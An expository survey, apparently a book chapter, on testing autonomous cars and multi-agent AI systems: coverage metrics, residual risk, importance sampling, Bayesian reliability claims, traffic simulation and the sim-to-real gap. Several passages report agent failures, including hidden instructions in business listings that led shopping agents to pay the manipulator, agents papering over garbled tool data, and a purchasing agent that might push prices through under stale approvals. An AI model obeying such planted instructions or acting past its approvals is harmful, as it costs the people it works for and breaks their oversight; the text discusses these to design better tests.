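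*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known objection to coverage in ordinary software testing. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared 31,000 test suites for five Java programs, planting artificial faults in the code and counting how many each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage caught more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that developers should not use coverage as a quality target.

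Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) in a reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, which argues that the size of a test suite is not a confounding variable. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, so comparing suites of a fixed size may remove part of the benefit being measured. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) adds that developers rarely choose between suites for the same program and usually need to judge the one they have. It found that, across many open-source projects, the share of statements executed was a better predictor of the number of artificial faults caught than other coverage measures were.

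Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the 2014 analysis with real bugs and more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. Models whose tests covered more of the code's branches also found more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, and it stayed the same when every suite had ten tests, although it rests on only 13 data points. Among suites by the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. Coverage therefore helped to identify the better models but was little help in identifying the better suites from a given model.

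The correlation was also weak when the models wrote tests for code that already contained the bug. They often treated the faulty behavior as intended and wrote tests that expected it. Coverage of agent workflows has the same weakness, because both Kahani and Bagherzadeh's method and FLARE infer the intended behavior from the code. If a developer gives the FAQ agent the seat tool by mistake, the graph lists it as an allowed use, and a test that triggers it raises the coverage. To catch the mistake, the company needs a separate record of which agents should have access to which tools.

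A test can also exercise the right tool and miss a wrong answer. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the customer-service tools return garbled data, and the agents sometimes turned it into a plausible reply. These runs passed because the test checked only that the agent called the tool, did not crash, gave a reply and did not show the customer a raw error.

The most direct evidence from agent systems concerns the harness, the ordinary software around the language model. Xiong, Ge and colleagues examined ten widely used systems in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026). On average, the developers' own tests executed 44% of the harness lines that depend on the model's output and caught 34% of artificial faults in that code. Test suites with higher coverage also caught more of the faults, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is partly because a test can't catch a fault in a line it never executes.

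Xiong and colleagues then built a test generator that achieved higher coverage than existing ones. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best alternative detected 2. This supports using coverage to find neglected code, but the generator also sets up more realistic data and program states, which may explain some of the difference. Its tests still missed most of the bugs, and the study did not measure coverage of interactions between agents.

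Kahani and Bagherzadeh propose a similar experiment for interaction but leave it to future work. A researcher would damage a workflow, for example by removing a restriction or sending a handover to the wrong agent, and check whether test suites with high structural coverage detect the change.

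## How much risk remains after a scenario set is fully covered?

Even after a system passes every test in a fully covered scenario set, its developer doesn't know the residual risk, which is the failure rate to expect in use after testing and repair. That rate depends on how often each scenario occurs and on the failures that a limited number of tests could have missed in each category.

### The probability of failure per scenario

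In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues measure residual risk by the chance of failure in a randomly drawn scenario, which they call the probability of failure per scenario (pfs). The operational profile gives each scenario x a probability, Op(x). If I(x) is 1 when the system fails in x and 0 when it doesn't, then

pfs = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

"Failure" can mean a death, a crash or a near-miss, as long as the developer settles on one meaning.

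The weighted sum over categories, mentioned at the start, follows from splitting this integral. Let Op_i be the total probability of all scenarios in category i, and θ_i the probability of failure when a scenario from that category occurs:

θ_i = (1 / Op_i) ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx, over the scenarios in category i

Category i therefore contributes θ_i × Op_i, which gives

pfs = Σ θ_i Op_i

This requires categories that don't overlap. Categories in many driving catalogs do overlap, since one car can cut in while another overtakes, so a developer would have to assign each event to a single category.

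The same system can have a different pfs for each user. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies operational profiles to language models. According to Zhao (2026) in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, that paper used results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. By the formula above, a user whose questions were 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second would see errors in 16% of cases. With the opposite mix, the error rate would be 38%.

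### One hundred categories, fifty passes each

Suppose a developer divides the operating domain into 100 categories and runs 50 tests in each, and the system passes all 5,000. Coverage is 100%. By the same reasoning as in the mileage calculation, we can find the failure rate at which a category would still get through its 50 tests 5% of the time:

(1 − θ_i)^50 = 0.05, which gives θ_i ≈ 5.8%

If one category, say following another car, makes up 60% of real scenarios, it alone allows a pfs of 0.6 × 5.8% = 3.5%.

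Now suppose the developer had instead drawn 5,000 tests from the operational profile. About 3,000 of them would have involved following another car, and a result with no failures would have supported a bound of about 0.06%, almost 60 times lower. The difference arises entirely because the original tests did not match how often each category occurs in real use. If every category made up 1% of real use, 50 tests in each with no failures would also support a bound of 0.06%.

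Even the 5.8% bound assumes that the tester drew scenarios within the category in proportion to how often they really occur. Fifty points on an evenly spaced grid or fifty easy variants would not support it.

### Which method finds the important faults?

Developers test to find and repair faults as well as to measure the system. Zhao compares testing for faults to driving practice, where an instructor keeps returning to the difficult maneuvers. Running equal numbers of tests per category might be a good way to find faults even if it is a poor way to measure the system.

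Zhao and colleagues examine this with a simple model. The system has a single fault, which causes a failure in a share q of real scenarios. If a test exposes the fault, the developer repairs it completely and doesn't introduce another. After t random tests, the fault survives with probability (1 − q)^t, so the expected pfs is

q (1 − q)^t

With category testing, the tester runs t_i tests in category i, and each has a chance d_i of exposing the fault. The expected pfs is then

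q × (1 − d_1)^t_1 × (1 − d_2)^t_2 × … × (1 − d_n)^t_n

If a fault is equally easy to expose in every category, as a general weakness in recognizing objects might be, category testing is better than random testing only if the chosen scenarios expose the fault more often than ordinary traffic does. For a fault that affects one real scenario in 1,000, a thousand random tests miss it 37% of the time. A thousand chosen scenarios would miss it 14% of the time if each were twice as likely to expose it, and 61% of the time if each were half as likely.

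The other case is a fault confined to one category. The tester divides the tests equally among the n categories, and within the faulty category the tests are no more revealing than real traffic. Category testing is then better if that category makes up less than 1/n of real use, and worse if it makes up more. (The paper's closing sentence on this case states the reverse, but its own inequality gives this result.) For a fault that affects one real scenario in 5,000, with 100 categories and 5,000 tests, the chances are:

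| Category with the fault | Share of real use | Fault survives category testing | Fault survives random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.1% | About 1 in 70,000 | 37% |
| Common | 60% | 98% | 37% |

In both rows, the fault does the same damage in use, so a developer who doesn't know where the faults are has reason to use both methods.

Many repairs may also reduce risk very little. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A test campaign that searches for unusual scenarios could lead to the hundred repairs and leave the five-year fault in place. These figures count all failures equally, so a developer worried about a rare but deadly fault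 should calculate a separate rate for deaths.

### Importance sampling

A developer can run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and still estimate the pfs, by giving each result a weight that corrects for the change. This is called importance sampling. If f(x) is the real probability of a scenario and g(x) is its probability in the tests, each failure counts as f(x) / g(x) failures:

pfs ≈ (1 / n) Σ I(x) f(x) / g(x)

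Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 has a very short gap, and the tester uses short gaps in half of 10,000 tests. Each short-gap failure then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. If 25 of the 5,000 short-gap tests fail and no others do, the estimate is 25 × 0.002 / 10,000, or five failures per million cut-ins. Ten thousand cut-ins sampled at their normal frequency would include only about ten short gaps and would probably produce no failures.

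Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, tried this on a simulated car with cruise control and automatic emergency braking. They fitted distributions to about 174,000 recorded lane changes by slower cars in Michigan, then used an iterative search to shift the distributions toward more dangerous ones. They estimated the crash rate from 4,020 simulated miles, while ordinary driving would have taken 47 million miles to reach the same precision. Part of that gain comes from leaving out the driving between lane changes. For close approaches short of a crash, the shifted distributions reduced the number of simulated lane changes needed from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16.

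The tester has to know the real distribution f, at least in the region where failures happen, and g must give every failing scenario a reasonable chance of appearing. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove that if g misses some failing scenarios, the estimate can settle on a value that is far too low while the usual error checks look fine. For example, suppose a system fails when a quantity with a standard normal distribution is above 4 or below −3.5. A tester who knows only about the upper region and samples around 4 will see plenty of failures and a stable estimate of about one in 32,000, although the true rate is about one in 3,800.

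Their own method avoids this by estimating an upper bound, but it requires that if a scenario causes a failure, any more extreme scenario does too. This is plausible for shorter gaps and higher speeds, but it makes little sense for the wording of a supplier's message, which has no obvious order from less to more extreme.

Researchers have begun to use importance sampling on language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) mixes the original distribution into the shifted one to keep the weights bounded. If a tenth of the tests come from the original distribution, no failure can have a weight above ten. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a model's responses to one fixed prompt would be failures. To get a failure rate for a deployment, a developer would also need to know how often each prompt occurs. In a group of agents, many prompts come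 from other agents, and the developer can't calculate the probabilities of messages from a supplier's model it has no access to.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer usually has some evidence about safety before road testing starts, such as verification of a simple emergency-stop system. Bayesian inference can combine prior beliefs based on this evidence with test results. But it normally requires a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and when tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify.

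Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, have the assessor state only a confidence a that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, along with a lowest rate that is physically possible. Many distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the required bound p after testing. When no failures occur, this worst case puts probability a exactly at ε and the rest just above p. To reach confidence c, the number of clean miles or scenarios has to be about

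n = ln[ c(1 − a) / ((1 − c)a) ] / (p − ε)

Let p be the human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let the goal be a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it matches human drivers. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. The classical calculation gives 275 million, but its "95% confidence" refers to how often an unsafe car would pass.

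Prior evidence can cut the test to a quarter, but only if the 90% is justified. One way to justify it is with a track record, meaning the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that met their goals. Groups of AI agents have hardly any such record. Also, no amount of driving without failures can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

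After a failure, the method also requires much more testing than a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. To support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles, while the Bayesian calculation requires 1.15 billion.

### What a coarse log can support

Operational logs often record that something failed but not how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) work out how this missing detail affects conservative Bayesian claims. Their example is an automated car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly.

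The paper proves four theorems, covering assessors who know the type of each failure and assessors who don't, under two sets of prior beliefs. As long as nothing fails, all four require the same number of decisions, so knowing the failure type makes no difference.

Suppose the monitor then fails once, just after the assessor has reached 95% confidence. An assessor using a coarse log would calculate that a finite number of further clean decisions will restore that confidence. If the assessor knows the type of failure, and assumed beforehand only that the total failure rate isn't zero, no number of clean decisions will restore it. If the assessor also assumed a tiny minimum rate for each type, recovery is possible but can take about a thousand times as many decisions as the number calculated from the coarse log.

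This happens because the weaker assumption allows the possibility that a good monitor never misses a danger. One missed danger is then strong evidence that this monitor isn't good. A coarse log doesn't show whether a failure was a missed danger or a needless intervention, so the evidence looks weaker than it is. An assessor can therefore use the most pessimistic distribution that fits the log and still be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every way the recorded failures could divide into types, and keeping the lowest confidence. Two failures, for example, could be two missed dangers, two needless interventions, or one of each.

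The purchasing company would have this problem if its log recorded only "payment error", which could mean that the payment agent paid an order it should have stopped or stopped one it should have paid. Logging the type of error is hard because once the agent stops an order, nobody sees what would have happened if it had paid. For cars, someone has to reconstruct the alternative outcome from the recorded data. The theorems assume that these reconstructions are correct. The failure rates in the examples are illustrative.

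### When other agents change the profile

These calculations all assume that the profile and the failure rates stay constant. Suppose that in the company's pilot, 1% of orders involve a late price increase, and the purchasing agent mishandles 2% of those. Late increases then contribute 0.02% to the pfs. If the suppliers' agents learn that they earn more by waiting for approval before raising prices, the share of orders with late increases might rise to 20%, and the contribution to 0.4%. If they also learn which wording works best, the purchasing agent might mishandle 10% of these cases, which would raise the contribution to 2%, a hundred times the pilot figure, without any change to the purchasing agent.

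One response is to use a range for each share instead of a single number. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of language-model agents. If m of M logged cases belong to a category, the range for its expected share runs from m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s), and a larger s gives a wider, more cautious range. With 3 late increases in 200 orders and s = 2, the range is 1.5% to 2.5%. But this range only allows for the small size of the sample, so it would not have included the 20%.

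The earlier example left out an advantage of testing each category equally, which is that the bound still holds if the mix of categories changes. After 50 clean tests in each of 100 categories, 5.8% is a valid bound on the failure rate in every category, and therefore in any mix of them. A developer who drew the 5,000 tests from the profile would have run only about 20 in a typical rare category, enough for a bound of 14%. If suppliers' agents then steered most interactions into that category, the original 0.06% bound would no longer apply. Even the 5.8% bound doesn't hold against agents that search within a category for the cases that fail. The risk from those agents depends on whether a failing case exists and how quickly they can find it.

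Updates are a more limited problem because some evidence may carry over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before its software changes. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. The same calculation applies when the surroundings change rather than the car. A company could use it when a supplier replaces its sales agent, provided the company finds out about the replacement and has some basis for estimating how likely it is that the new agent is no worse.

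Zhao therefore proposes that anyone making a reliability claim specify the version, users and period it covers, and the changes that would invalidate the claim. In a customer support example, a company accepts a version only if it is 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes. That would take 119 randomly drawn disputes without a serious failure, few enough that the company could repeat the test after each important change.

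### Are the tests still independent?

The formula (1 − θ)^n multiplies the chances of passing each test, which is correct only if the results are independent. Suppose the 5,000 tests came from 100 sessions of 50 orders each, and all the orders in a session succeed or fail together because the agents share a memory. The company then has only 100 independent results, and its bound rises from 0.06% to 3%. Real sessions would fall between these two cases.

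Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemical substances, ten times each, and took a majority vote. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed seven times, always on the same substance. Repeating a substance therefore added much less information than testing a new one would have, and the researchers put the effective number of tests between 9 and 267. Their estimates favored the best single model over the vote when they counted each run separately, but they could no longer tell which was better when they counted substances instead.

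Assessors can include doubts about whether tests are independent in the calculation, but the results are sometimes odd. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that, unless the assessor has enough confidence beforehand, confidence in the system eventually falls as tests without failures accumulate. A very long run without failures could come from a reliable system or from one that does well while conditions stay favorable and then fails repeatedly. In some cases, the assessor would be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none. Salako and Zhao also identify conditions under which assuming independence does little harm.

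Wiping the AI agents' memories between tests would make the tests independent again, but it would also exclude the learning that changes the profile in deployment, where the agents keep their memories. The tester can instead treat a whole run as one test, such as a simulated month of orders, letting the agents remember within each month and wiping their memories before the next. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such months contain a serious failure, the company needs 59 simulated months without one, or 299 to show that fewer than 1% do.

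## How should the other participants behave in the simulation?

A simulated month of orders needs suppliers, and a simulated cut-in needs another driver. Records show how these participants responded to whoever they were dealing with at the time, so the tester has to decide how they respond when the tested system acts differently.

In log replay, the other participants repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested system does. In reactive simulation, a model controls them and responds to the tested system. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the nuPlan driving tests, which allow either method for cars. The tests do not include reactive pedestrians or cyclists, whose behavior is harder to model.

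### How each method can mislead

Log replay works as long as the tested car drives almost exactly as the recording car did. If it brakes a little earlier, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and runs into it.

In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) measured this effect at the ride-hailing company Lyft. They tested a planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path, that was trained to imitate human drivers. They ran it both in log replay and among cars controlled by a neural network trained on 1,000 hours of recordings.

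| Problem | Log replay | Reactive simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Another car hits the tested car from behind | 60 | 2 |
| The tested car is too passive | 32 | 124 |

Many of the 60 rear collisions were false alarms, in which the tested car drove slightly slower than the recording car had and the replayed car behind it didn't adjust. Replay also hid a real fault in the planner, which would not set off at an intersection while the cars around it stood still. In replay, those cars always moved off as recorded, and the planner followed. In the reactive simulation, they sometimes stayed still, and the planner did not set off either.

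The figure of 124 may be too high, though. The simulated drivers had also learned by imitation, using the same kind of network as the planner, and Bergamini and colleagues found that they had the same fault. In some of these standoffs, the planner and a simulated driver may each have been waiting for the other, where a human would have moved.

Reactive simulation can also rank systems wrongly. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its preferred speed and its gap to the car ahead. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, compared traffic that follows this formula with traffic controlled by a learned model. These are some of their scores, out of 100, on a set of difficult scenarios:

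| What controlled the tested car | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75 | 67 |
| PlanTF, a learned planner | 60 | 73 |
| A replay of the human driver | 69 | 86 |

A developer would choose PDM-Closed after testing in rule-based traffic and PlanTF after testing in learned traffic. The last row suggests that the rule-based traffic is less realistic, since a replay of what a human driver did in the same place should score well. PDM-Closed also has an unfair advantage in rule-based traffic because it uses the Intelligent Driver Model in its own planning.

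The learned traffic also favors some drivers over others. Only the cars most involved with the tested car react, while the rest replay the recording, which helps the replayed human. The learned traffic and PlanTF both imitate recorded driving, so PlanTF may also have an advantage. On a random selection of scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead in both kinds of traffic.

Researchers disagree about whether rule-based traffic is too passive or too aggressive. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes such drivers as too accommodating, while *nuPlan-R* reports that they forced their way through junctions. Both can be true, because the formula makes a car yield readily to whatever is in front of it but ignore a car approaching from the side.

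### Scoring realism

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, runs a public comparison of simulated road users called the Sim Agents Challenge. It works as follows.

1. Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded traffic. They simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users.
2. Software measures features of the simulated traffic, such as speed and distance to the nearest object, and sorts the values into bins. For each recorded moment, it finds p, the share of simulated values in the same bin as the real one. If a car was really traveling at 12 m/s and a quarter of its simulated speeds fall in that bin, p is 0.25.
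3. For each feature, the software combines the T recorded moments into a geometric mean:

m = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

4. The final score is a weighted average over the features:

score = Σ w_j m_j

The challenge originally scored models on nine features, covering motion, interaction with other road users, and position on the road. The current rules, in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, add running a red light. Models score better if their simulated futures vary, because real drivers might do any of several things. In one comparison, 32 different futures scored 11% higher than one future repeated 32 times.

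Under the 2023 rules, a model in which every participant kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287, and the winner scored 0.645. A perfect copy of the recorded future scored only 0.722, because the software pools values from different moments and a car's speed changes over eight seconds.

Scores under the 2025 rules are not comparable with these. The constant-speed model now scores 0.3985, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports first place on the leaderboard with 0.7858, and *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865. Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but according to its *Challenges* page, the leaderboard remains open.

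A difference of 0.0007 probably doesn't matter, partly because the recordings contain errors. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 scenarios and found apparent collisions in 4.2% of the recorded paths and apparent departures from the road in 16.3%. She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labeling errors. Collisions and road departures carry half the weight in the score. An imaginary driver that copied the recorded humans exactly, except that it never collided or left the road, would score 0.72 and rank 35th out of 36.

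The score also doesn't measure how well the simulated traffic responds to a car driven by someone else's software, which is the ability testers need most, because the entrant's model controls both the tested car and the traffic. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 2,636 scenarios where the tested car departs from its recorded path, for example by turning the other way. With log replay, the tested car collided with other cars in 83% of the scenarios.

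The learned models did much better than replay, but much worse than expected from their realism scores. TrajTok, which won the 2025 challenge, caused about one collision with the tested car per 100 scenarios when it controlled every car. When the tested car followed its own path, TrajTok caused 14 per 100. One version of a model scored higher on realism than its predecessor but reacted slightly worse. The tested car's path was fixed in advance, so these scenarios don't show what happens when both sides keep adjusting to each other.

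A tester can rely less on any one traffic model by using several. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) runs the same planners against rule-based drivers, drivers that imitate humans, and drivers trained by trial and error. If a planner does well in only one kind of traffic, the developer has reason to distrust that result.

### Unfamiliar partners

Training a system among copies of itself can hide its weaknesses. Suppose two delivery robots learn in a narrow corridor and both settle on passing to the left. They never collide in training, but a robot from another company that passes to the right will meet them head-on.

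*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem with Melting Pot, a test that places trained agents among unfamiliar partners in more than 80 scenarios. The scenarios involve sharing resources, dividing up tasks and choosing between private and common benefit. Writing so many partners by hand would have taken a lot of work, so the researchers trained them instead. Agents that had performed well in training had weaknesses that their training scores had not revealed.

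The agents in Melting Pot acted in simple game worlds. The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, extended the approach to language-model agents, which had to negotiate and cooperate in ordinary language. Such exchanges are closer to the purchasing example, where a partner can change the situation with a single sentence.

### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a market, built at Microsoft, in which language-model agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller has 33 and 99. All are fictional, and the businesses are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

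Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as free parking. The researchers score a purchase by its utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who gets everything for $18 gains $40 − $18 = $22. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without the requested parking loses $18.

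When each customer's agent received the three best-matching businesses, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the customers' total gain close to the best possible. With an ordinary keyword search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced that total by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but a test with only three suppliers would have missed the decline.

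The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time. In the 60% case, they chose the third offer 13% of the time. A supplier could therefore gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its price. These figures may overstate the harm to customers, however. The researchers used three identical businesses in a related test of search order, and if the offers here were also identical, customers lost nothing by taking the first.

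Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, fake reviews or instructions hidden in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while hidden instructions often led agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the manipulator. So a developer who tests only with honest sellers could miss large differences in how models respond to manipulation.

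The researchers wrote these tactics in advance, and nobody in the market learned from earlier sales. Bansal and colleagues describe repeated encounters as a natural extension, which could let a seller learn on its own that quick answers win.

### Copies that fail together

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's taxis froze mid-ride across the city. Videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

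According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had prepared its cars to treat intersections with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of a large power outage. But the cars sometimes request remote confirmation before proceeding, and many did so at around the same time during the outage. This created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

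Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests, remote staff or stopped cars, so we can't tell how much of the disruption came from the backlog. The company attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the outage itself. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted cellular networks. A car without a connection can't get help, however many staff are free. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who treat each car as a separate case may struggle to clear such a jam.

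Invented numbers illustrate how such a backlog can stop a fleet. Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once per hour of driving, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. Ten workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so 500 requests cause almost no delay. Now suppose an outage raises the rate to five requests per hour of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would make 2,500 requests an hour, more than twice what the workers can answer. Cars stop and wait until the rate falls to 1,200, which happens when only 240 are moving:

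240 × 5 = 1,200 requests per hour

The other 260 cars are standing still at any moment, and the average wait is 260 / 1,200 hours, or 13 minutes. A simulation of one car at a dark signal would show a 30-second pause, which would count as a pass. Repeating it 10,000 times would not change the result, because a worker would always be free.

This can happen because all the cars run the same software, so the same event makes them all ask for help, and because they all depend on the same group of workers. Reid and colleagues' monoculture collapse, described earlier, covers only the shared software. Cars running different software could also overload a shared help desk if an outage confused all of them. Identical cars could all make the same mistake without needing help.

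Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so they would proceed more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests at dark signals, but other events can still affect many cars at once. On July 4, 2026, dozens of its cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

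### What a test of AI agents has to vary

The purchasing company's simulation could have the same flaws as a driving simulator. If the company replays a supplier's recorded messages, the price increase arrives 40 seconds after approval even if the purchasing agent has asked the supplier to hold the price until Friday. A real supplier might have agreed, so the replay can produce a false alarm. If the company instead uses a language model to play the supplier, and the model gives in to every objection, the purchasing agent will pass without facing a persistent seller.

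The evidence from driving and from simulated markets suggests five things to vary.

| What to vary | Why it matters | Values the purchasing company could try |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of models | Two planners changed places when the traffic model changed | Sales agents on one model, on several, or on several plus a simple script |
| Share of copies | Lyft's planner and its simulated traffic had the same fault | The purchasing agent's model also runs none, one or all of the other agents |
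| Other parties' incentives | Some models failed only among dishonest sellers | Sales agents instructed to keep the customer, raise the margin, or exploit approvals |
| Adaptation | Fixed opponents can't discover new tactics | Sales agents remember 0, 10 or 50 earlier orders |
| Load on shared resources | One car at a dark signal would have found help available | 2, 20 or 60 orders awaiting the manager |

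Copies of the purchasing agent's model share its mistakes, and they could also let a supplier rehearse in private. A supplier whose sales agent runs on the same model could try a hundred wordings on its own copy and send only the one that worked. The company usually can't see which model a supplier uses, so it should test with copies even if it has no evidence that any supplier uses one.

The simulated months described earlier already let the sales agents keep their memories from one order to the next. To test adaptation, the company should also compare early orders with late ones. An average over all the orders would hide a rising failure rate, and the rate might still be rising when the test ends.

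The manager is this company's equivalent of Waymo's remote staff. If each approval takes five minutes, four large orders a day take 20 minutes. But if a shortage leads the suppliers' agents to raise 60 prices above the $10,000 limit within an hour, the manager has five hours of work, and many of the quotes are valid only that day. The test has to show what the purchasing agent does while it waits. The agent might let the quotes expire, which costs money, or send the new prices to the payment agent under the old approvals, which breaks the rules.

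Five factors with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 settings. Eleven well-chosen settings are enough to include every pair of values, but a failure like Waymo's may require three conditions at once, such as identical agents, a common trigger and a busy manager. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 27 settings. For the company to have the earlier 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of months contain a serious failure, separately for each setting, it would need 59 simulated months without one in each, or at least 27 × 59 = 1,593 in total. It could start with the setting that most resembles the outage, in which every agent runs on the same model, the sales agents exploit approvals, and 60 orders are waiting for the manager.

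## Do results in simulation hold on physical vehicles?

Besides realistic road users, a simulation needs cameras, brakes and tires that behave like real ones. Researchers call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap. They measure it by checking whether the simulated camera image looks like a real one, whether the automated car brakes and steers as it would on the road, and whether the test has the same pass or fail result.

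A simulation can correctly predict whether a physical vehicle passes a test without closely matching its behavior, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that in a cut-in, the simulated car stops 8 m short of the other car and the real one stops 3 m short. The behavior differs a lot, but both cars pass. If the simulated car stops 20 cm short and the real one needs 30 cm more to stop, the behavior is almost the same, but the real car hits the other car and the simulation has wrongly predicted a pass.

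A wrong verdict can be a false alarm, where the system fails in simulation but passes in reality, or a missed hazard, where it passes in simulation but fails in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, while missed hazards can put an unsafe car on the road.

### A pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared safety verdicts from simulation and from a full-size car. They ran Apollo, an open-source driving program, on a Lincoln sedan at a California test site and in a detailed virtual copy of the site. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and then continues. The parameters are when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A run counts as unsafe if the center of the car, which is 2.1 m from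 its front bumper, comes within 2.5 m of the center of the pedestrian.

The researchers simulated 1,294 versions, of which about 2% were unsafe. They chose seven for the track: two unsafe ones, three safe ones with parameters close to those of unsafe tests, and two safe ones with parameters far from those of any unsafe test. They left out a group of unsafe tests in which the pedestrian starts late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. A dummy on a motorized platform played the pedestrian. Eight people needed half a day to set everything up, and each of the 23 runs took 10 to 15 minutes.

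| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Safe, and far from unsafe tests | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy. It braked at first, then kept inching forward while the dummy stood still. Judging by the recorded data, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Four of the six unsafe runs overall probably happened because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

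Of the 15 physical runs that simulation had predicted to be safe, 14 (93.3%) were safe. In the unsafe run, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, center to center, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. The closest distances in two more runs of the same test were 5.73 m and 6.36 m, so the simulation was close to the usual result but did not predict the exception. In another test, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs.

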